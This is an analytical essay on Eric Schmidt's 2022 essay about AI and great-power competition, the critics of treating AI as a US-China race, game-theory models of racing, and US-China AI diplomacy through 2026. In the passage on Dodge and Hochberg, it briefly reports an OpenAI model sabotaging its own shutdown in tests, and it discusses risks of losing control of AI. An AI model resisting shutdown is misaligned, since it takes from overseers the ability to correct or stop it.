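# Eric Schmidt's 2022 essay on AI and great-power competition, and the critics of treating AI as a race

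## What Schmidt argued in 2022

In spring 2022 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published the essay *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He argued that AI was changing both commerce and war, that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that the United States needed a comprehensive strategy to stay ahead. He also wanted rival powers to explore limits on military AI, and the United States and China to continue some joint research. The essay is part of a wider dispute over whether governments should treat AI as a race between nations. Most critics of the race framing were responding to other texts, and several wrote before the essay came out.

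Schmidt had also been executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and parts of the essay come from that book. His interest in China was well known by then, though The Wire China's 2022 profile of him, *The Bridge Builder*, said it was unclear why he had taken up the rivalry so fully. Schmidt pointed to China's declared goals in AI, quantum computing and robotics.

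Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US government panel, from 2019 to 2021. Congress created the panel in a 2019 defense act, and Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, according to the *Preface* to its *Final Report*. The *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that China had the power, talent and ambition to pass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change. It called for doubling non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that opens the report, Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, asked for "whole-of-nation action." They called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

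Critics use the term "race framing" for the language that runs through such documents, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win and the other will lose. An arms race is a narrower kind of contest, in which rival states build up weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. It can start without either state wanting a fight, because steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

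### From network platforms to nuclear weapons

Schmidt begins with business, and specifically with "network platforms", by which he means digital services that become valuable by gathering large numbers of users, often across borders. Each new user makes the service more attractive to the next, so a handful of companies end up with most of the market, and AI increasingly drives their growth. Many countries therefore depend on foreign companies to design and host the platforms they use, and on foreign regulators for continued access and updates. A useful platform can spread through a country's commerce and industry until the country can hardly do without it, and the platform's home state could then threaten to switch it off in a crisis. Schmidt concedes that this leverage is hypothetical but says security planners increasingly take it into account. If Chinese platforms won, he writes, Beijing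 could also harvest foreign users' data and extend parts of its domestic system of control abroad.

The same reasoning applies to American companies. In *AI and Great Power Competition*, a short summary of the essay, Polcumpally (2023) remarked that the worry seems paradoxical in someone so closely tied to Google. Schmidt describes the choices open to Europe and India, which rely heavily on platforms from elsewhere. But he wants the United States to win the competition for platforms, and he does not dwell on what an American victory would mean for countries that depend on American platforms.

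Schmidt then argues that governments can use advertisers' methods of studying consumers for espionage, coercion and disinformation tailored to each recipient's biases. An adversary with enough data on someone's finances, health and daily habits could build a model for influencing that individual. Schmidt calls this the major counterintelligence problem of the AI era. AI can also help malware change its form to escape detection. Digital attacks may come too fast for a state to assess, so it may let an automated system strike back, or perhaps strike first.

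Time pressure is also his main worry about conventional war. When machines set the pace, opposing systems may interact in ways nobody planned, people may misread signals, and leaders have less opportunity to de-escalate. Schmidt thinks the danger grows if militaries rush unreliable systems into service. He is more tentative about nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, and states protect that ability by putting missiles in submarines or moving them around on land. If AI made those missiles easier to find, a state could no longer count on retaliating. He writes that some of these concerns are "largely theoretical for now".

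### China's prospects and the evidence for them

Schmidt argues that only the United States and China have the resources, companies and talent to lead the world in AI. He considers China a peer in some areas of research and already ahead in certain applications, and he writes that it could become the preeminent AI power within a decade. He had told a Senate committee almost exactly this in his testimony *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (2021). He cites no source for the forecast in either text.

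The essay cites little evidence. Apart from one ranking, every work in its endnotes is Schmidt's own or comes from the commission he chaired. The ranking is the Global AI Index by Tortoise Media, a London news company, which scored countries on 143 indicators of talent, infrastructure, research, government strategy and commercial activity. The United States came first overall and China second, followed by a tier of about ten countries, all US allies or partners. Schmidt concentrates on the talent scores, where the United States scored five times higher than China, India came second, and Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and France also placed above China. He concludes that the United States should keep attracting the best researchers and work more closely with its allies.

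Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who ran Tortoise's index, explained part of how it measured talent to Zicari (2020), in *On The Global AI Index*. A leading indicator was the number of data scientists in each country, which her team took from GitHub, Stack Overflow, Kaggle and LinkedIn. These are all American websites, where programmers share code, answer questions, enter competitions or list their careers. A Chinese engineer who uses Chinese sites instead would not appear in the count. Chatham House (2023) pointed out that more than a dozen of the index's indicators drew on LinkedIn data, which users largely enter themselves, and that LinkedIn is far more popular in some countries than in others.

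The fivefold gap therefore partly reflects differences in visibility, though the index doesn't show how much. India's second place in talent, despite a much lower overall score than China's, may have the same cause. Better figures have been hard to find. *Talent In, Talent Out*, a later study by interface of 1.6 million AI professionals, omitted China's domestic workforce for lack of data.

Schmidt's reading of the index is also somewhat circular. He writes that the centrality of talent "emerges" from it, but Mousavizadeh told Zicari that her team had treated talent as a priority from the start. She acknowledged that the weights were subjective, although her team's tests suggested that they had little effect on the ranking. Schmidt also argues that the best talent produces the best research and products. This is plausible, but the index can't establish it, because it shows only that the same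 country scores high on all three.

The index offers mixed evidence for the forecast about China. According to JW Insights, a trade news site, China's overall score rose from 58.2 to 62.9 in the 2021 edition, against 100 for the United States. In a second interview with Zicari (2021), *On the New Tortoise Global AI Index*, Mousavizadeh attributed the rise mostly to research and still described the United States as "streets ahead". Yet in the first interview she had cited experts who expected China, at its current rate of growth, to take the lead in five to ten years. Schmidt himself calls the index a snapshot, and a snapshot of an American lead is weak support for a prediction that the lead will vanish. His advice on talent has held up better. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, but the number of AI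 researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

### How to stay ahead

Schmidt's remedy begins with a "hybrid approach", in which government and industry align their efforts more closely and the government takes a more assertive role than Americans have been used to in recent decades. He writes that American companies move faster than any government, but that even the largest cannot match China's resources or make the nationwide investments the United States needs.

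He gives two examples. One is the National AI Research Resource, a commission proposal that Congress had already taken up, which would open computing power, data and testing facilities to researchers outside the big companies and elite universities. In his Senate testimony, Schmidt had described it as a partnership with cloud companies that would subsidize computing for researchers and students after checking their identity and purpose. The other example is chips. The United States relied almost entirely on foreign factories, especially in Taiwan, for the most advanced chips, and an attack, a natural disaster or a hostile government could cut off the supply. Schmidt wants the country to meet the commission's target of staying "at least two generations ahead of China", where a generation is one round of improvement in chip manufacturing, and to keep several sources of advanced production at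 home. He does not explain why two generations would be enough or estimate what any of this would cost.

The essay also contains a plan for technology relations with China, in five parts:

1. some "purposeful decoupling" of particular links that create unacceptable vulnerabilities, for example in areas with clear military uses;
2. continued cooperative research where both countries benefit significantly;
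3. continued trade between the two technology sectors;
4. more collaboration on scientific problems that the two countries share;
5. more federal money for research and development, which would help the United States win the competition for platforms.

The first item in the essay's abstract is "selective decoupling", which means cutting the technology ties with China that create serious vulnerabilities and keeping the others. Three of its five parts preserve or extend ties, and only one cuts them. Schmidt writes that severing links that support basic research and benefit American firms would be counterproductive. Qu reported in *US-China tech war* that a group Schmidt led had already concluded that some "bifurcation" between the two technology sectors served American interests.

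Schmidt recommends protecting sensitive industries by screening foreign investment and using export controls, which are government limits on selling certain goods abroad. He mentions export controls only briefly, as one "targeted" tool. In later debates the term refers mainly to limits on advanced chips and the machines that make them, and NSCAI had been moving toward such controls since its *Interim Report* (2019). About 90% of the industry that builds chip-making machines was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so the commissioners saw an opportunity for the three countries to act together.

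Schmidt's proposals for cooperation also lack detail. He doesn't name a research project that American and Chinese scientists should share or a field in which they should start.

### Limits on military AI

Schmidt writes that realism should lead rivals to explore limits on destructive, destabilizing or unpredictable uses of AI even while they compete. These could include some form of arms control or, if that proves too ambitious, confidence-building measures, which are smaller steps that reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Talks with China or Russia, he writes, should begin with each side learning in general terms what the other is doing, so they can develop a common vocabulary and some sense of each other's red lines. He also wants the United States to publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and then seek the same commitment from other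 states. Finally, he wants the major powers to slow the spread of AI weapons. He expects this to be very hard because building a sophisticated system takes a great deal of computing power, but running a copy generally does not.

Schmidt argues that any restraint has to be reciprocal, which he considers the hardest part. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads and know their yields, but an AI system's capabilities change. Once developers have trained a system, others can copy it easily and run it on fairly small machines. With the technology of 2022, inspectors would find it difficult or impossible to detect such a system or verify that a state did not have one. A state might also switch a system from reconnaissance to targeting, and from targeting to killing without human approval, with few technical obstacles. Schmidt notes that more than half a century of nuclear diplomacy had produced only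 fragmentary results, and he expects diplomacy on military AI to be harder still. He concludes that governments should begin talking anyway and fund research on verification.

Most of these proposals come from the commission, whose final report develops them further in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners thought a joint pledge on human control of nuclear launch would help even though nobody could verify it. A state that trusts its rivals not to automate their launch systems has less reason to automate its own. They also noted that China had recently shown more interest in discussing military AI but had resisted a formal dialogue on strategic security for nearly a decade, an obstacle Schmidt leaves out of the essay.

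The commissioners' restraint did not extend to supporting a global ban on autonomous weapons, which they opposed partly because they did not trust Russia and China to follow ethical standards. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted this position with the warnings of human rights and arms control advocates. In the essay, Schmidt neither repeats nor withdraws the commission's opposition to a ban.

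### Whether he called for mobilization

Schmidt uses the phrase "major national effort" for something that successive administrations had already set out to do, and he asks the government to keep up the momentum. People often summarize the essay as a call for national mobilization against China, but it does not contain the words "mobilization", "race" or "arms race". The closest it comes to the last two is "AI arms control".

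There is some basis for summarizing Schmidt's essay as treating AI as a race. He says that closer alignment of government and industry is "needed to win", writes throughout of staying ahead of China, and treats platforms as a market that one country's firms will take from the other's. This is a mild form of race framing, whether or not he uses the word "race". He departs from it in the passages on research and trade, where he expects both countries to gain.

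Schmidt's writing for Congress was closer to a call for mobilization than the essay was. The commissioners wrote of a "race for AI supremacy", and in his testimony Schmidt called the threat of Chinese leadership in key technologies "a national crisis". The Nation's headline on the commission's final report, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race with China*, would not suit the essay. But the commissioners also asked for a regular high-level dialogue with China, partly to find common ground on problems such as climate change, as VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* noted. Summaries can easily leave out such cooperative proposals. Polcumpally's covers Schmidt's proposals on nuclear stability but omits his five-part plan, which included joint research.

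Schmidt's essay does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) says the term has no clear one. The commission had considered AGI in 2019 and set it aside in favor of "narrow" systems built for particular tasks. Schmidt does worry about cyberweapons that spread well beyond their targets, and about weapons whose makers don't know exactly how powerful they are, but he does not consider a general AI system escaping human control. MeriTalk reported that a different congressional commission later made AGI its top priority and asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for it.

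Schmidt wants a lasting lead over China in chips, and he also wants China to accept reciprocal limits on military AI. His larger omission is that he never asks whether pursuing the lead would make the limits harder to get, as the security dilemma would predict. The commission had heard a version of this problem in talks with industry and universities. Its 2019 interim report includes a warning from those talks that keeping American know-how and hardware from China could speed up China's own development. The report also lists the danger that some nations would lower their safety standards and adopt AI before it was ready.

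## Whether race framing makes AI less safe and cooperation harder

Before Schmidt's essay appeared, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI as one. They worried about corner-cutting on safety and governance, and about a greater chance of conflict. They granted that the language partly reflected events, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together.

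A race is dangerous if competitors gain by taking risks. Showing that race framing is dangerous is much harder, because it requires evidence that the framing changes what governments believe or do.

A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs, which the think tank CNAS (2019) summarized, argued that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from a general belief in a race, which would lead everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. The article dismissed fears of a robot uprising, but some critics now take loss of control much more seriously.

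In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing to AGI or superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. At most one country can win the race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

War could start in several ways. Schmidt worried about time pressure, but a nuclear power that is falling behind might also hand its launch decisions to a machine. Rivals may judge each other's AI differently, so both might expect to win a war. A state might also attack because it believed it would soon be unable to resist a rival whose AI was improving fast. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this kind of preventive war is likely, because officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing another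 nuclear power's data centers. But they think a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Rendall and colleagues base their argument about control on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. They argue that a race leaves less time and money, and fewer people, for research on this problem. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Even if most developers are careful, the least careful one may decide the outcome for everyone. In support, they quote a 2025 paper in which Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

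They admit that nobody knows how likely such a loss of control is. Even if superintelligence is impossible, the familiar dangers of an arms race would remain.

### How a belief can start a race

This example uses invented numbers. Two states are developing AI, and each chooses to be fast or careful. Winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth 40, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time. The risk of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one is fast and 35% if both are.

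When both states are careful, the contest is worth 70 to each on average, halfway between winning (100) and losing (40). They avoid disaster 95% of the time, so each can expect 66.5. A state that goes fast against a careful rival can expect 0.8 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40), or 75.2. The table gives the other results and shows how they change if losing is worth 90 instead of 40.

| Choices | Risk of disaster | Expected value if losing is worth 40 | Expected value if losing is worth 90 |
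|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 66.5 each | 90.25 each |
| One fast, one careful | 20% | 75.2 (fast), 36.8 (careful) | 79.2 (fast), 72.8 (careful) |
| Both fast | 35% | 45.5 each | 61.75 each |

If losing is worth 40, a state does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and end up with 45.5 each, when they could have had 66.5 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If losing is worth 90, a state does better by being careful whatever its rival does. The better choice changes from fast to careful when losing is worth about 62.

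The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the value of second place differs. Suppose losing is really worth 90, but both governments believe it is worth 40. They will both go fast and get 61.75 each, when they could have had 90.25. Believing that the winner takes all can therefore create a race that the real stakes don't justify. The essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, make a similar point. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry less about whether the framing is accurate than about it becoming self-fulfilling.

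In the example, though, a state that values losing at 90 should stay careful even if its rival is racing. So American race framing would draw China into a race only if it changed how China viewed losing, for instance by persuading Beijing that Washington would use a lead to dominate it.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a fuller model in which two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can use the technology. If it uses the most capable version it knows how to build, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. It can instead use a weaker version that it understands better. The model also includes enmity, roughly how bad each state thinks it would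 be for the other to win.

The results in *Safety Not Guaranteed* depend on how far behind the lagging state is and how hostile the two states are, though hostility never makes the race safer. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close behind will cut corners on safety, because a gamble is its best chance of winning. If it then draws level, the shared danger falls.

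The model therefore supports the critics if race framing makes rivals more hostile. But it also implies that a long lead can be safer than a close race, which is a better argument for Schmidt's target of a two-generation lead in chips than any he gave. That argument does not extend to a short lead over a hostile rival.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire, because states may then use a technology they would otherwise have left alone as too dangerous. In the invented example, if losing is worth 70, both states are careful and the risk of disaster is 5%. If researchers then halve every risk in the table, going fast becomes the better choice for both states, and the risk of disaster rises to 17.5%. In their model, safety research is more likely to reduce the overall danger when enmity is high.

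### Race framing as a case against regulation

Companies and politicians have often cited China as a reason not to regulate AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by a co-author of the 2026 paper *When the Chips Are Down*, collects many examples. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful AI models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy mentioned China more than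 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright limits on training data.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes the reasoning behind the race as a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win and expects to impose them later from a position of strength. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that leads don't last, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His evidence that good rules don't slow developers is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental regulation.

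Abiri sees something similar in China. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI, though they kept security assessments and strict rules on content. He acknowledges that the evidence about China's motives is more circumstantial, because the government makes policy in private.

These cases show that people use race framing to argue against regulation, but not how often it works. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The House passed the ban, but it never became law. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, said that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had proved Trump right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order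 on AI. R1 came out on the day of the revocation, so it can hardly have been the reason.

People have also used the same framing to defend opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to justify restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Under Trump, Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia argued that America would win by spreading its technology, and Sacks preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. So people often seem to use the race to defend a policy they already favor. AI companies had commercial reasons to oppose SB 1047, and many would probably have opposed it even if China had no AI industry.

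Still, an appeal to national security can persuade people who would dismiss a company's complaint about costs. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done. But the ban on state laws failed, which suggests that this doesn't always work. Race framing seems to make deregulation easier to defend, but nobody has shown that it decided any of these cases.

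### Why restraint might fail

Even if a race is dangerous, slowing down alone may not be a country's best choice. Katja Grace, who argued in Time in 2023 that AI is not an arms race, described the worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one might end up shaping the future. In the illustrative example, with losing worth 40, a state that becomes careful while its rival stays fast cuts the risk of disaster from 35% to 20%. But its own expected value falls from 45.5 to 36.8, while its rival's rises to 75.2.

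Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a version of this argument in 2024 to recommend that the United States race. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the country spend some of its time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration is interested in doing so. The Stafford model suggests that Aschenbrenner could be right about the value of a long lead, but it does not show that the United States can get one.

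An agreement would remove the problem if both sides kept it. Dodge and Hochberg (July 2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would not. They write that American law would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would ensure that its own developers could ignore it. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. Inspectors would struggle to find violations because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg point to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They want the United States to deny China advanced technology and move as quickly as possible.

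In this example, two states that promise to be careful each have a reason to cheat. If one secretly goes fast, its expected value rises from 66.5 to 75.2, and the honest state's falls to 36.8. Schmidt also thought that limits on military AI would be very hard to verify, but he wanted talks to begin anyway.

But the alternative that Dodge and Hochberg propose has a similar weakness. They argue that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, citing an alleged scheme to divert Nvidia chips through Singapore and Chinese organizations' attempts to access restricted chips through cloud services. They then recommend strict export controls, which would depend on policing the same chips. They also describe an OpenAI model that sabotaged its own shutdown in tests, and call it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such capabilities. But they do not explain how the United States would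 keep control of the systems it built at full speed. According to a note at the end of the article, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part containing the argument about verification.

Rendall and colleagues agree that verification is a serious obstacle to any ban on superintelligence, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, which might succeed even if other initiatives fail. One country could also publish what it learns, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Fear of cheating is a much weaker objection to this kind of cooperation than to a ban, although safer technology could still encourage recklessness.

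### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, much the same commitment Schmidt had proposed in his essay. The leaders reached this understanding two years after Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports, and amid much talk of a race, so race framing does not rule out cooperation.

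The statement is a poor test of whether China would keep a promise that required concessions, because it included no inspections and neither government gave up a weapon or slowed a program. Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would respect such a limit, especially weaker ones that were losing ground. The statement may still reassure rivals, as the NSCAI hoped such a pledge would.

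There is some evidence that race framing has made cooperation harder in other ways. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one gathering there said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it is plausible that one country's framing could weaken advocates of caution in another.

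Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wrote earlier in 2026 that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another nation set the global standard. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Before Trump and Xi met at the White House that month, the two governments were considering an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Sedensky's (2026) *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

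After the meeting, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the announcements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese government called it AI. Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the new term.

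When Bessent described the plans on November 10, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His statement is stronger evidence for the critics than the company lobbying, because he was the official making the decision and he gave the race as his reason for avoiding limits.

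The disagreement continued on November 19, when Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg would see Xi's position as self-interested, because they think China gains from any rule that slows the leader.

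So far the two governments have agreed to share information, which requires neither to give up much, but they have not addressed the pace of development. An incident channel could make a race less dangerous without slowing it. Its value will depend on practical details, such as who staffs it and what happens after an alert. Two months after the announcement, public statements still had not specified either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

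## Whether the United States and China are racing

People who say that the United States and China are in an AI race may mean that the two countries' militaries are arming against each other, that both countries are trying to build AGI first, or only that they are close enough in AI for one to overtake the other. The evidence for each claim is different, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

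### Military spending

Schmidt objected to the term "arms race" in 2017, partly because AI is a tool with many uses and not a weapon, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, made the same objection. They added that it was unclear what a country would have to do to win, since machine learning can do anything from recognizing objects to composing symphonies. They still considered American leadership in AI imperative. They also credited the NSCAI's interim report with proposing official talks with China and Russia on military AI, AI safety and the use of AI in nuclear command, and thought these proposals deserved more attention.

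Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used a more exact test, the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. It requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of at least two rival states, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth is 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Even if the Pentagon had tripled that sum in a year, its total budget would have grown by less than 1.5%.

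The figures have risen since then. Transformer reported that the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. That is well above Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to total military spending, not AI alone. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the defense budget and described an "adoption competition" over which military could put the technology to use. The $800 million and the $5 billion clearly count different things, and Scharre acknowledged that military AI is hard to count. He made a good case that the United States was not spending as if it were in an arms race, but his case about China was weaker because his test also needs Chinese figures, which he did not give.

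Scharre thought the two countries were in a security dilemma, and that this was dangerous enough. In 2016 Robert Work, later Schmidt's vice chair on the NSCAI, had asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Each military might automate more to keep up, until neither had much control over a war. Some Chinese scholars, at least one of them at an army college, had already written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

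Scharre also warned that officials who believe in a race may skip tests. His main example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that militaries skip tests when they are in a hurry, but not that believing in a race makes them do so.

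A statement by Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, is closer to what Scharre feared. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In January 2026 Hegseth had announced a strategy to accelerate American "military AI dominance", according to the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. Although stating a priority is not the same as deploying an unsafe system, he was explicitly accepting a safety risk because he believed in a race. Scharre had advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" for this reason. He thought the NSCAI had set a better example, because it recommended faster adoption but also devoted a chapter to the risks.

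### What China is trying to build

AGI could serve as the finish line that Pascal and Hwang could not find in 2019, but China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which the Chinese cabinet issued in August 2025, is a program for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which China could achieve without building AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues this emphasis.

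Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Chinese developers are competing differently from American ones, by concentrating on making models efficient, getting people to adopt them, and building AI into robots and other physical systems. He compared the two industries' spending in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's annual spending.

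China's results on adoption are mixed. In a McKinsey survey cited in CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, 56% of organizations in Greater China used AI, compared with 57% in North America. But China had about 2 million factory robots operating in 2024, more than five times as many as the United States.

China may have some interest in AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about trying to achieve it, as Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026. He also attributed China's approach partly to constraints on its industry, not only to Beijing's priorities. A company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will work on efficiency, and its spending will look modest, whether or not it wants AGI. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported in January 2026 that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations. If the shortage of chips explains their caution,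 more chips could change their behavior quickly.

China's military use of AI could threaten the United States even if China's leaders have no plan to build AGI first, because an army can use AI to find targets or fly drones without anything like AGI. Schmidt said in 2017 that China would use AI for both commercial and military purposes. Pascal and Hwang, who rejected the arms race framing, still called China's pursuit of military AI aggressive.

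Public plans do not reliably show whether a country is racing. In 2017 Schmidt read China's national AI strategy and concluded, "we know what they are doing: they have announced their strategy!" People who now cite the AI+ Initiative as proof that China is not racing also assume that a published plan reveals what a government is doing. But a government may publish goals it cannot meet, leave out programs it wants to keep secret, or change course when the technology improves. The available evidence suggests that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that their government puts more weight on using the AI it has. The evidence does not show a state-led effort to reach AGI quickly, though it cannot rule out a secret one.

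### How far apart they are

How close China is to the United States in AI depends partly on which skill is measured. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Three months later the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to close the gap. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, or building the part of a program that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). But Kimi did much worse than the leading American models at cyberattacks in a preliminary assessment by American and British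 government testers (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Such percentages are hard to interpret because two models that have nearly mastered a test will get similar scores even if one is much better at harder problems. Estimates in months avoid this problem, but they jump whenever either country releases a new model.

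By November, estimates of the American lead had gone up again. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it might reach nine. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, explained that Chinese companies had stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. That month, Washington and the American labs moved to block all three.

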